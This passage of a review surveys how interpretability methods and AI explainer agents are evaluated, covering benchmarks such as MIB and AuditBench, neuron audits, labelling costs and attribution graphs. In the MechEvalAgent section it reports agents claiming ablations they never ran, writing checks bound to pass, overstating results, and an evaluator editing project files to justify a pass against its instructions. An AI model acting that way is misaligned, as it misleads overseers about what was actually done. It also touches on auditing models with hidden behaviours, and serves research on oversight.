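With 100 random features, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. That is enough to judge one feature chosen in advance. If researchers tested 100,000 features at that threshold, about 1,000 could pass by chance, so claims about individual features would need many more random comparisons.

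A feature that fails this test may still matter. In a trained model, a feature for the single word "cat" could help predict the next word, even though a random network has a feature that is just as easy to describe. The comparison with random networks tests only whether a label score is evidence of learning.

### From built targets to ordinary models

*MIB* allows a rare comparison of methods on a built circuit and on an ordinary model that does the same task, choosing between two names. The table lists six of the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on both, along with random selection. Higher is better in the first column of scores and lower is better in the second.

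| Method | Built circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing values with those from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing values with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random selection | 0.44 | 0.75 |

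Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random selection on the built circuit, so anyone who used the built circuit to choose a method for GPT-2 would have rejected the best one. The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero across all ten methods and about 0.35 without exact patching.

This comparison is limited. It covers only one built circuit, and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The columns also measure different things. The first shows whether a method found the true connections, and the second shows whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace everything else with values from another prompt. Methods that use the same replacement have an advantage in the second column. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to assume that a ranking will carry over.

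*AuditBench* raises similar doubts, even though it compares only deliberately built targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same 14 behaviours into the same base model in different ways, and whether internal tools helped depended on the training method. If a change in the training method can reverse a result, it is risky to extend that result to behaviours that nobody planned. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on targets trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will most resemble future models.

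Zhong and colleagues defend simple targets by arguing that a tool that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to solve a hard one. The argument works if the built target is easier in every way that matters. *Pando*'s models are easier in several ways, since their fields are clearly named and their rules use at most four fields. But a narrow rule added by fine-tuning may be harder for some tools. The SAEs in *Pando* and *AuditBench* came from earlier public releases and were not trained on the fine-tuned models, so they may have lacked features for what fine-tuning added. Their failure is good evidence about using existing SAEs to audit a newly altered model, but weaker evidence about SAEs trained on the model being audited.

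Success on these tests can also be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tool could find a planted behaviour by detecting that change but miss a similar behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training.

The random-network result is easier to extend to other models than an error rate from built targets, because it makes a more limited claim. It refutes the idea that a high label score always indicates a learned mechanism, and a single counterexample is enough to do that for any model. The error rate applies to ordinary models only if the explainer makes similar mistakes on them and on built targets. Researchers could check this by having the explainer predict the effects of interventions on both kinds of model, since they can measure those effects without knowing either model's full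 mechanism.

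## How AI agents compare with published human analyses

People have explained a few circuits in ordinary models by hand, so researchers can give an agent one of these circuits and compare its explanation with the published one. The published explanation serves as a reference answer, which is useful because ordinary models, unlike those in *AuditBench*, were not given a hidden behaviour for an agent to find.

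Interpretability agents of this kind date back to MAIA (2024), which studied vision models. It generated and edited images, tested how a neuron responded to them, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. HyVE, DAFI and other recent agents work similarly on language models.

### Reproducing six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits from earlier papers. They told it which components belonged to each circuit, gave it 20 prompts, and asked what each component did. The agent could see which tokens an attention head attends to, apply the logit lens, patch in activations from prompts it wrote, and look up the position of every token so it could target its experiments.

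In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 (head 9.9) on the earlier task of naming who gets the drink, Mary or John. It found that the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. The agent wrote five hypotheses, ranging from a rule about giving to a preference for names early in the sentence. To tell them apart, it replaced "gave" with "talked" and "listened", swapped the order of the names, added a third person and ran patching experiments. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that name. In the published analysis, 9.9 is a "name mover" head, which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

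After the agent had described every component, Claude Opus 4.1 grouped those with similar roles, separately at each token position. The baseline was the one-pass version of the system, which used patching results from randomly chosen comparison prompts.

GPT-5 judged each explanation by picking the published description that fitted it best. Haklay and colleagues calculated two scores for how often this pick matched the correct published group, one for single components and one for whole groups. A third score measured, without using the descriptions, whether the system had grouped the components as the human researchers had.

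The last column of the table gives a baseline for the first of these scores. It is the score an explainer would get by giving every component the description of the largest published group.

| Task | Target model | Components | Published groups | Score for one repeated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Choose the right name | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
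| Predict a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

A given score therefore means much less on the box task than on the names task. The year task is easier still, because one published group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLP layers. A judge could tell them apart by component type alone.

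Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times per task and grouped the results of each analysis five times, giving fifteen groupings per task. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total and did about as well as the one-pass baseline. Both systems came fairly close to the published analyses but did not consistently match them.

This could mean that the agent learned little from its extra experiments, or that the scoring didn't capture what it learned. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the scoring.

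### Doubtful answers and uncredited experiments

Some of the published descriptions may be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues (2024) described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which should attend to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still describe the head's most common behaviour, but an agent could score lower for giving a more qualified and more accurate description.

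The box task has the same problem on a larger scale. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box C contains the". Prakash and colleagues (2024) had described 40 of the attention heads as fetching the correct object. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, 28 gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time. Head 24.5 did so 17% of the time, and the logit lens showed that its output favoured a wrong object in 66% of cases.

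Comparing final answers also gives no credit for how an explainer reached them. The agent often wrote prompts to find where a hypothesis failed. On the names task, it tried sentences in which both people act, and others about a company and a client. The one-pass baseline could not do this. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 responds to human names but not to companies. This could be a detail that the published description leaves out, or it could be an error. The judge would probably choose "name mover" in either case, so the score would be the same.

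### Memory or experiment

An explainer can also match a published analysis because that analysis was in its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the names circuit in GPT-2 without giving it experimental results or web access. It correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, but wrongly added two other heads to one group. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but made more mistakes.

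Claude's recognition of the task would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned it during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. It also made mistakes, which one might not expect from a model that had memorised the answer. One of the few clues was that the one-pass system called head 9.9 a "name mover".

Informed guessing is harder to rule out than recall. When asked about the box circuit, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit. It then proposed steps broadly like the published ones: linking each object to its box, storing the link, finding the box in the question, and retrieving the object. Researchers have studied only a few simple behaviours in this much detail, and there are few plausible ways to carry them out.

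To find out whether the systems used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it by degrees. For each experimental result, they randomly shuffled the values and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{real result} + \alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the evidence intact, and an $\alpha$ of 1 replaces it with noise. If the explainer relied only on memory, its accuracy should stay the same as $\alpha$ increases. Accuracy on the names task changed little at an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or 0.6, but fell sharply for both systems above 0.7.

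The drop shows that the systems were not relying only on memory of the circuit. The lack of change at lower levels has two possible explanations: memory could have filled the gaps, or the real pattern could have remained visible through the noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "table" 0.01, and shuffling swaps the two. At an $\alpha$ of 0.7, "Mary" falls to 0.28 and "table" rises to 0.63. That result is misleading on its own, but if shuffling promotes a different irrelevant word on each prompt while the correct name stays near the top, an explainer that compares ten prompts can still work out what the head does.

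Even the drop above 0.7 does not show how much memory helped when the evidence was good, because an explainer might remember the circuit but abandon that memory when the results plainly contradict it. Renumbering the heads would test this more directly, since the agent's instructions include the layer and head number. An explainer that recalled "9.9 is a name mover" would then give wrong answers, while one that relied on the experiments would be unaffected. Testing on circuits that were unpublished when the explainer was trained would also prevent recall, though not informed guessing.

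### Scoring groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answer. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (the query and key weights) and another that determines what information it passes on (the value and output weights). If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The test has four steps:

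1. Exchange the query and key weights of two heads, run the model on 40 examples, and measure how much its next-token probabilities change.
2. Do the same with only the value and output weights exchanged.
3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads.
4. Repeat this for every pair of heads, and check whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

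The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With $P$ for the normal probabilities, $Q$ for those after the swap and $M$ for the average of the two, it is

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t\log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t\log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}}$$

The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no tokens in common. If the model normally gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and swapping the query and key weights makes the names equally likely, the distance is 0.38. If swapping the other weights gives 0.10, the distance between the two heads is the average, 0.24.

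The silhouette score then grades the grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with an $a$ of 0.12 and a $b$ of 0.24 scores 0.5. If the two distances were swapped, it would score −0.5, which suggests that it belongs in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average of its heads' scores.

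The table gives these averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the published groups. The year task is missing because its heads form a single published group, with no other group to compare them to.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Agent's best | One-pass baseline | Correlation with agreement |
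|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 (0.07) | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.12 | −0.08 (0.13) | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 (0.08) | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.15 | 0.00 (0.08) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 (0.13) | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.17) | 0.30 | 0.00 (0.10) | 0.51 |
| Colours | −0.28 (0.07) | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.07) | 0.05 | 0.02 (0.05) | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 (0.01) | 0.17 | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.09 | −0.09 (0.02) | 0.38 |

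On the names task in GPT-2, the agent's groupings score 0.03 on average, compared with −0.28 for random groups and 0.21 for the published ones. The agent's scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs will score between −0.06 and 0.12, and about 37% will score below zero. A single run will therefore probably produce a grouping much better than random, but it is unlikely to match the published analysis, which scores two standard deviations above the agent's average.

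This spread also makes it hard to rank the systems. The agent's average is 0.11 higher than the one-pass baseline's, but a single baseline run would score higher than a single agent run about a quarter of the time. The averages are uncertain too, because the fifteen groupings come from only three analyses. The agent's average has a standard error of about 0.02 if all fifteen groupings are independent, but about 0.05 if the five groupings of each analysis are nearly identical. Every run here started from the same circuit, so the variation from SAEs and circuit algorithms described earlier would add to this spread.

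Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score to choose among several runs. This should work well for the names task in GPT-2, where runs with higher scores usually agreed more closely with the published groups. In Pythia, the correlation was almost zero, so the highest-scoring run would probably match the human analysis no better than one picked at random.

A more basic limit is that the test grades the groups but not the explainer's descriptions of them, so an agent could describe every group wrongly and keep the same score. Two heads with little influence on the output will also seem alike, whatever each does. The comparison with random groups may overstate how well both systems did, because the systems sorted heads separately at each token position. The random groups matched the systems' groups in size but apparently not in position, so some of the advantage could come from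 information the researchers supplied. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that leaves several problems with human comparisons unsolved.

### Checking how agents reach their conclusions

None of these scores would show that an agent had reported an experiment it never ran. Finding such problems requires reading and rerunning the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built the evaluator MechEvalAgent to do this. It compares a project's plan, code and report with one another, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold on new data or another model.

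They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent tried to replicate a known result, and in another ten it investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People had written the other ten for published papers.

More than 90% of the projects, including the human ones, failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. The standard was strict because the evaluator ran three times and an item failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 10% of the time, 27% of sound items would fail. Some of the reproducibility failures were coding errors that the agent fixed a few steps later.

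The share of checks passed gives a better comparison. Human projects passed 78.9%, agents' replications 75.0% and agents' open-ended projects 75.7%. The largest gap Bai and colleagues report is in how projects reported uncertainty. Six of the ten human projects gave adequate error bars or significance tests for their main results, but none of the agents' twenty did.

Individual cases are more worrying than the averages:

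- An agent replicating the names circuit wrote that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its own test showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's normal performance, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name.
- An agent studying unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit. Ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.
- An agent studying acronyms calculated its main score on the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, and the full dataset gave 0.72.

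In the acronym case, the undisclosed shortcut made the result look worse, so agents' errors do not always favour them. The first two cases are more serious for causal grounding, because each agent ran the right kind of test and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the results.

Other agents did not run a real test. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan describes agents that claimed to have done ablations when their code contained none. Some agents described checks as causal validation even though the checks involved no intervention. One "validation" step only looked up whether a component was on the agent's own list, so it was bound to pass. Tan does not say how often these failures occurred, but they show that a claim of causal validation in a report is not evidence until someone has looked at the code.

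People make some of the same mistakes as AI agents. One human project reported tests of robustness to attack but did not include the code for them, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, needs checking too. Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, the experts missed more than a third of the known failures. If none are, 43% of the evaluator's findings were false alarms. The experts generally rated its reasoning as correct, which favours the view that the additional failures are real. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was judged by only one of them.

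The evaluator agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks when it could run the code, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could not run the code or could see only the report. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files. They also noted that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback. Tan says the group does not yet know how to evaluate the evaluator.

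### Agents that explain features

Comparisons on single features raise similar questions about what the scores measure. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a supervisor directs two other agents. One searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as Spanish prompts from those in other languages. The other starts with a label for a feature generated in one pass, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and revises the label after seeing the results.

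Some revisions were clearly useful. For example, a one-pass label described one feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the revised label identified it as informal French.

Overall, a revised label ranked first for 83% of features when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These figures are hard to interpret because each original label was ranked against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and varied independently, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. If the four revisions were nearly identical to one another, the figure would be closer to 50%. The results could therefore reflect real improvement or only the extra attempts. Ranking five independent one-pass labels the same way would show how much the extra attempts help. The ranking also used no causal evidence by default, because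 the system's steering test was optional and did not count toward the ranking.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also compared their system with a human analysis by Gao's team at OpenAI, which had identified four important neurons for closing quotation marks in Python code. The system found two of the four in under two minutes, whereas the human analysis had taken about a day. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had already sorted the prompts into categories that included single-quoted and double-quoted strings. The system therefore had to find neurons that matched a known distinction, while Gao's team had to work out which distinctions mattered. One of the neurons the system missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so a search for differences between the two could not find it.

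Parkhamchuk and Payne tested an agent, a standard one-pass pipeline called Delphi, and human interpretability researchers on 27 SAE features. The humans, who could write prompts and steer the model, scored worse than either automated method.

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
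| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute much of the gap to the scoring. They argue that the scoring model has trouble applying a label with several conditions, even when that label is more accurate. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Their explanation is plausible, but their evidence that the human labels were better comes mainly from their own manual tests and quality criteria.

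The scores also affected how the agent worked. It could steer the model to see how a feature changes the output, but rarely did, because the results did not improve its detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rewrote its explanation 45 times without running another experiment, for a gain of about 2%.

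## Coverage and cost on large models

The agents in these comparisons explained a few dozen features and six circuits, almost all in small models. A claim that such a method scales can mean four different things.

| Meaning of scale | What the researcher counts | What a high figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the target model | Parameters | How much of the model anyone has explained |
| Components explained | Neurons or features with a label | Whether the labels are right or account for any behaviour |
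| Behaviour accounted for | Outputs that the explanation predicts or reproduces | Whether the explanation holds outside the tested prompts |
| Cost of checking | Model runs or money per explanation tested | Whether the check could have exposed a mistake |

Labelling more of a model's components does not necessarily explain more of its answers. A team could label every neuron in a small model without explaining any of its answers, or explain one answer from a huge model using twenty components and leave millions unlabelled.

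### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In OpenAI's 2023 study, GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but most of the labels were poor. Over 1,000 neurons had a simulation score of at least 0.8, though OpenAI considered most of them not very interesting. Huang and colleagues later audited this high-scoring group.

Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses. They also improved with more capable explainers and with changes to the target model's activation function, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. The method did worse on larger target models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Although the study covered every component of one model, it gave little reason to expect similar results on a larger one.

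Grading the labels also took a lot of compute. With ten 64-token fragments per neuron, the simulator had to predict 640 values for each label, or about 197 million for the whole model.

### Millions of features

SAEs greatly increased the number of components to explain. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2024 that Anthropic had announced millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and that OpenAI had followed with 16 million from GPT-4. These figures count the features that the SAEs extracted, and OpenAI claimed only that its features were often interpretable.

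In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for labelling features at this scale. They estimated that a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models contained tens of millions of features, and suggested that the largest Llama models might need billions. They reduced compute mainly by using detection and fuzzing for scoring, since these methods need only yes-or-no judgments, which take far less compute than predicting a value for every token.

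EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, estimated the cost of labelling and scoring 1.5 million features in GPT-2. The last column shows the cost for a billion features at the same price per feature.

| Method | 1.5 million features | One feature | A billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | $0.0009 | $0.9 million |
| New pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | $0.006 | $5.7 million |
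| Earlier methods with Claude | about $200,000 | $0.13 | $133 million |

At these prices, a large company could afford to label every feature in a very large model. But checking the labels gets harder as dictionaries grow. EleutherAI warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, and that the test gets weaker as features become rarer and more specific.

Suppose a label wrongly covers some extra case that appears in a share $q$ of text fragments. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one such fragment, a researcher needs

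$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

random fragments. If the extra case appears in one fragment in a thousand, that is about 3,000 fragments. If it appears in one in 100,000, it is about 300,000, for a label that cost a tenth of a cent to write.

Better-chosen counterexamples reduce the number. One approach takes them from texts that activate similar features, since a vague label is likely to include these by mistake. In another, a model writes texts from the label and the researcher counts how many activate the feature. This test can miss part of what a feature does. EleutherAI gives the example of a broad label such as "stop", for which the model might write only sentences with "don't" and none with "won't".

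*Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, describes existing crowdsourced human evaluations as noisy and costly. Most of them cover only the inputs that activate a component most strongly. The paper proposes two techniques to make such evaluation cheaper and more accurate.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced intervention scoring, which judges whether a feature's effect on the output is interpretable. It identified some interpretable features that the other scores had missed. But it requires running the target model with the feature changed, so each check takes more compute on a larger model. For detection scoring, researchers collect the target model's activations once and can reuse them to test any number of labels.

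### Cammarata's case for neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this impression was largely a misreading. Cammarata had started the neuron-labelling project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces, the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, while round shapes inhibit it.

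Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One language neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

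If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly without training an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for part of this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a circuit made of neurons need not be much larger than one made of SAE features. Their result concerns the size of circuits, and the neurons in a small circuit could still be hard to describe.

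Cammarata's evidence on language models comes from audits of sampled neurons:

| Audit | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, 7% two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Not yet published in detail | Described as similar |

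A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. The last two audits are preliminary, and Cammarata has promised a companion paper with the technical details.

### Whether the yardsticks match

The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Sampling error is a minor issue, since 70% of 500 neurons gives a plausible range of about 66% to 74%.

The 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons whose labels had a simulation score above 0.7 when the test mixed strongly activating fragments with random ones. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* points out that this was the study's most generous measure. With random fragments alone, the share was about 0.2%. A neuron could score below the threshold because it had several meanings, because GPT-4 wrote a bad label, or because the simulator applied a good label badly.

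The 70% figure is the share of neurons that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, judged to have one main meaning. This standard allows for small offshoots and weak activations that don't fit. Suppose a neuron's main meaning accounts for 40% of the variation in its activity. A label for that meaning can correlate with the activity at no more than $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63. The neuron could pass the 2026 audit but would fail the 2023 test even with a perfect simulator.

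The Qwen figure also counts poles rather than whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each end, and for some of those the two jobs will differ. This matters much less for GPT-2, whose neurons barely go below zero, but the difference in units means that comparing 70% with 90% does not show how interpretability changes with model size. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the reactions to it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but he too rejects comparing 1.7% directly with 90%.

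A fair comparison would apply both standards to both sets of labels for the same 500 neurons. If the new labels scored above 0.7 for most of the neurons, they would be an improvement by the 2023 standard too.

Even then, researchers would need to know how easily an explainer finds a common theme where none exists. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and links them as things Italy produces. An inventive model could probably find some link between almost any five things. As a control, researchers could mix examples from several neurons, present them as one neuron's, and count how often the auditor still reports one main meaning. The V-shape label has better support than a theme fitted afterwards because it makes predictions that could fail. It correctly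 predicts that the neuron will not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

*NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Its agents break a neuron's activity into simple conditions and cluster them by meaning. Without its refinement step, the method found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two results may be compatible. *NeuronScope* could put "diy" and "do it yourself" in two clusters, while the other method could treat them as a single job with an offshoot. The number of meanings therefore depends on how broadly a researcher defines a meaning.

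### What single labels leave out

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks that Cammarata's essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with one meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His objection about completeness would stand even if every label were accurate. As the Hindustan Times reports, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so a complete list of labels for individual neurons leaves nearly all combinations unexamined.

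The number of unexplained poles is also large. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons and therefore about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% are not understood, that leaves between 66,000 and 131,000 poles, and any dangerous ones could be among them.

Cammarata replies that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand. In a nearly complete map, every explanation has to fit those around it, as in a crossword, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore expects mapping a whole network to be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of smaller parts. But a crossword's clues constrain one another because someone designed it to have one solution, and networks may allow several, as Méloux and colleagues showed with small ones. Consistency between neighbouring labels would be strong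 evidence that they are correct if researchers used each label to predict the effect of an intervention on its neighbours, but much weaker evidence if the same explainer had adjusted the labels until they agreed.

### The price of a causal test

Researchers can intervene on every neuron in a fairly large model, at least for one question. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. At one second per reply, one machine would need about ten days for the full set. A second question would take another ten days, and, as with steering, the results would not show what each neuron does in ordinary use.

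Circuits need even more tests because there are more connections than components. Exact patching takes about one run per connection. EAP, described earlier, instead multiplies each activation's change by the output's sensitivity to it (the gradient), and one backward pass computes the gradients for the whole network. Take a model with one million connections, a tenth of a second per forward pass, and a backward pass that takes twice as long:

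| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | Time for one pair | Time for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | About 1,000,000 forward | 28 hours | 116 days |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | 7 forward, 5 backward | 1.7 seconds | 3 minutes |
| EAP, then exact patching of the top 1,000 | About 1,000 forward, 1 backward | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

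More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The gap between exact patching and EAP also widens with model size. If a larger model has ten times as many connections and each run takes ten times as much computation, exact patching takes a hundred times as much in total, while EAP takes only ten times as much.

This speed comes with a loss of accuracy, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and patching often makes a large one. Suppose the output rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 4, and then stays flat. The activation is 10 on the normal prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the output from 4 to 1, so the true effect is 3. The gradient at 10 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. If the researcher starts from the corrupted prompt and patches in the normal value, the true effect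 is still 3, but the gradient is 1 and EAP estimates 9. EAP-IG averages the gradient between the two activations. The gradient is 1 for a third of that path and 0 for the rest, so with enough steps EAP-IG gives 9 × ⅓ = 3.

A forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, reports the same pattern in a real model. Ranking neurons by activation difference times gradient identified a small group with an unusually large influence on the next token, and patching them could transfer facts from one prompt to another. The effects levelled off as the changes grew because the network's response was not linear.

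The loss is often small. On the names task in GPT-2, Mueller and colleagues found EAP-IG almost as good as exact patching. Researchers can also use a gradient method to choose a short list of connections and patch only those, as in the table's last row, but this still misses any connection whose estimated effect is wrongly zero. To look for such errors, they could patch a random 300 of the rejected connections. Even if none had an effect, up to 1% of the remainder, or nearly 10,000 connections, could still matter.

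Even patching every connection exactly would miss backups, which a researcher can find only by disabling several connections at once. A million connections form 500 billion pairs, and testing them all on one pair of prompts would take about 1,600 years at the same speed.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace the computation behind one answer from a large commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on a prompt and their effects on one another and on the output. Building one takes five steps:

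1. Train a network of interpretable features to reproduce the outputs of the target model's MLP layers. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the target on a prompt and record the active features. Add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's direct effect on later features then becomes a simple product of its activation and a fixed weight.
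4. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the answer, then group and interpret what is left.
5. Suppress or amplify the important features in the original model, to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes the best-known result. When asked to continue "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found features for possible rhymes already active at the line break, though they had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which is good causal evidence for a claim about one poem.

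The method therefore scales well with the size of the target model, but it covers little of the model's behaviour, because each graph explains one answer to one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Interpreting a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

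Error nodes account for part of what the graph leaves unexplained. Suppose that, at each step back from the answer, features carry two thirds of the influence and error nodes carry the rest. After three steps, the graph traces only $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, of the influence to a named source. Because attention is held fixed, a graph for the prompt "The year after 2000 is" can show that information about 2000 reached the last word, but not why an attention head attended to "2000". The graph also omits inactive features, although the model may have given an answer because a feature that normally blocks it was inactive.

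Arora and colleagues remove one of these gaps by using gradients to trace circuits through the target model's own neurons. They need no substitute network, whose output could differ from the original's. But the labels on the graph then depend on neurons being interpretable, so the dispute over Cammarata's audit applies here too.

### Models trained to read activations

Another way to reduce compute is to ask about a model's activations directly, without labeling millions of features to find the few relevant to the question. The user of an activation oracle, one of the tools in *AuditBench*, inserts an activation from the target model into the oracle's input and asks a question such as "Is this model hiding something from the user?" Developers train the oracle once, after which each answer takes a single model call.

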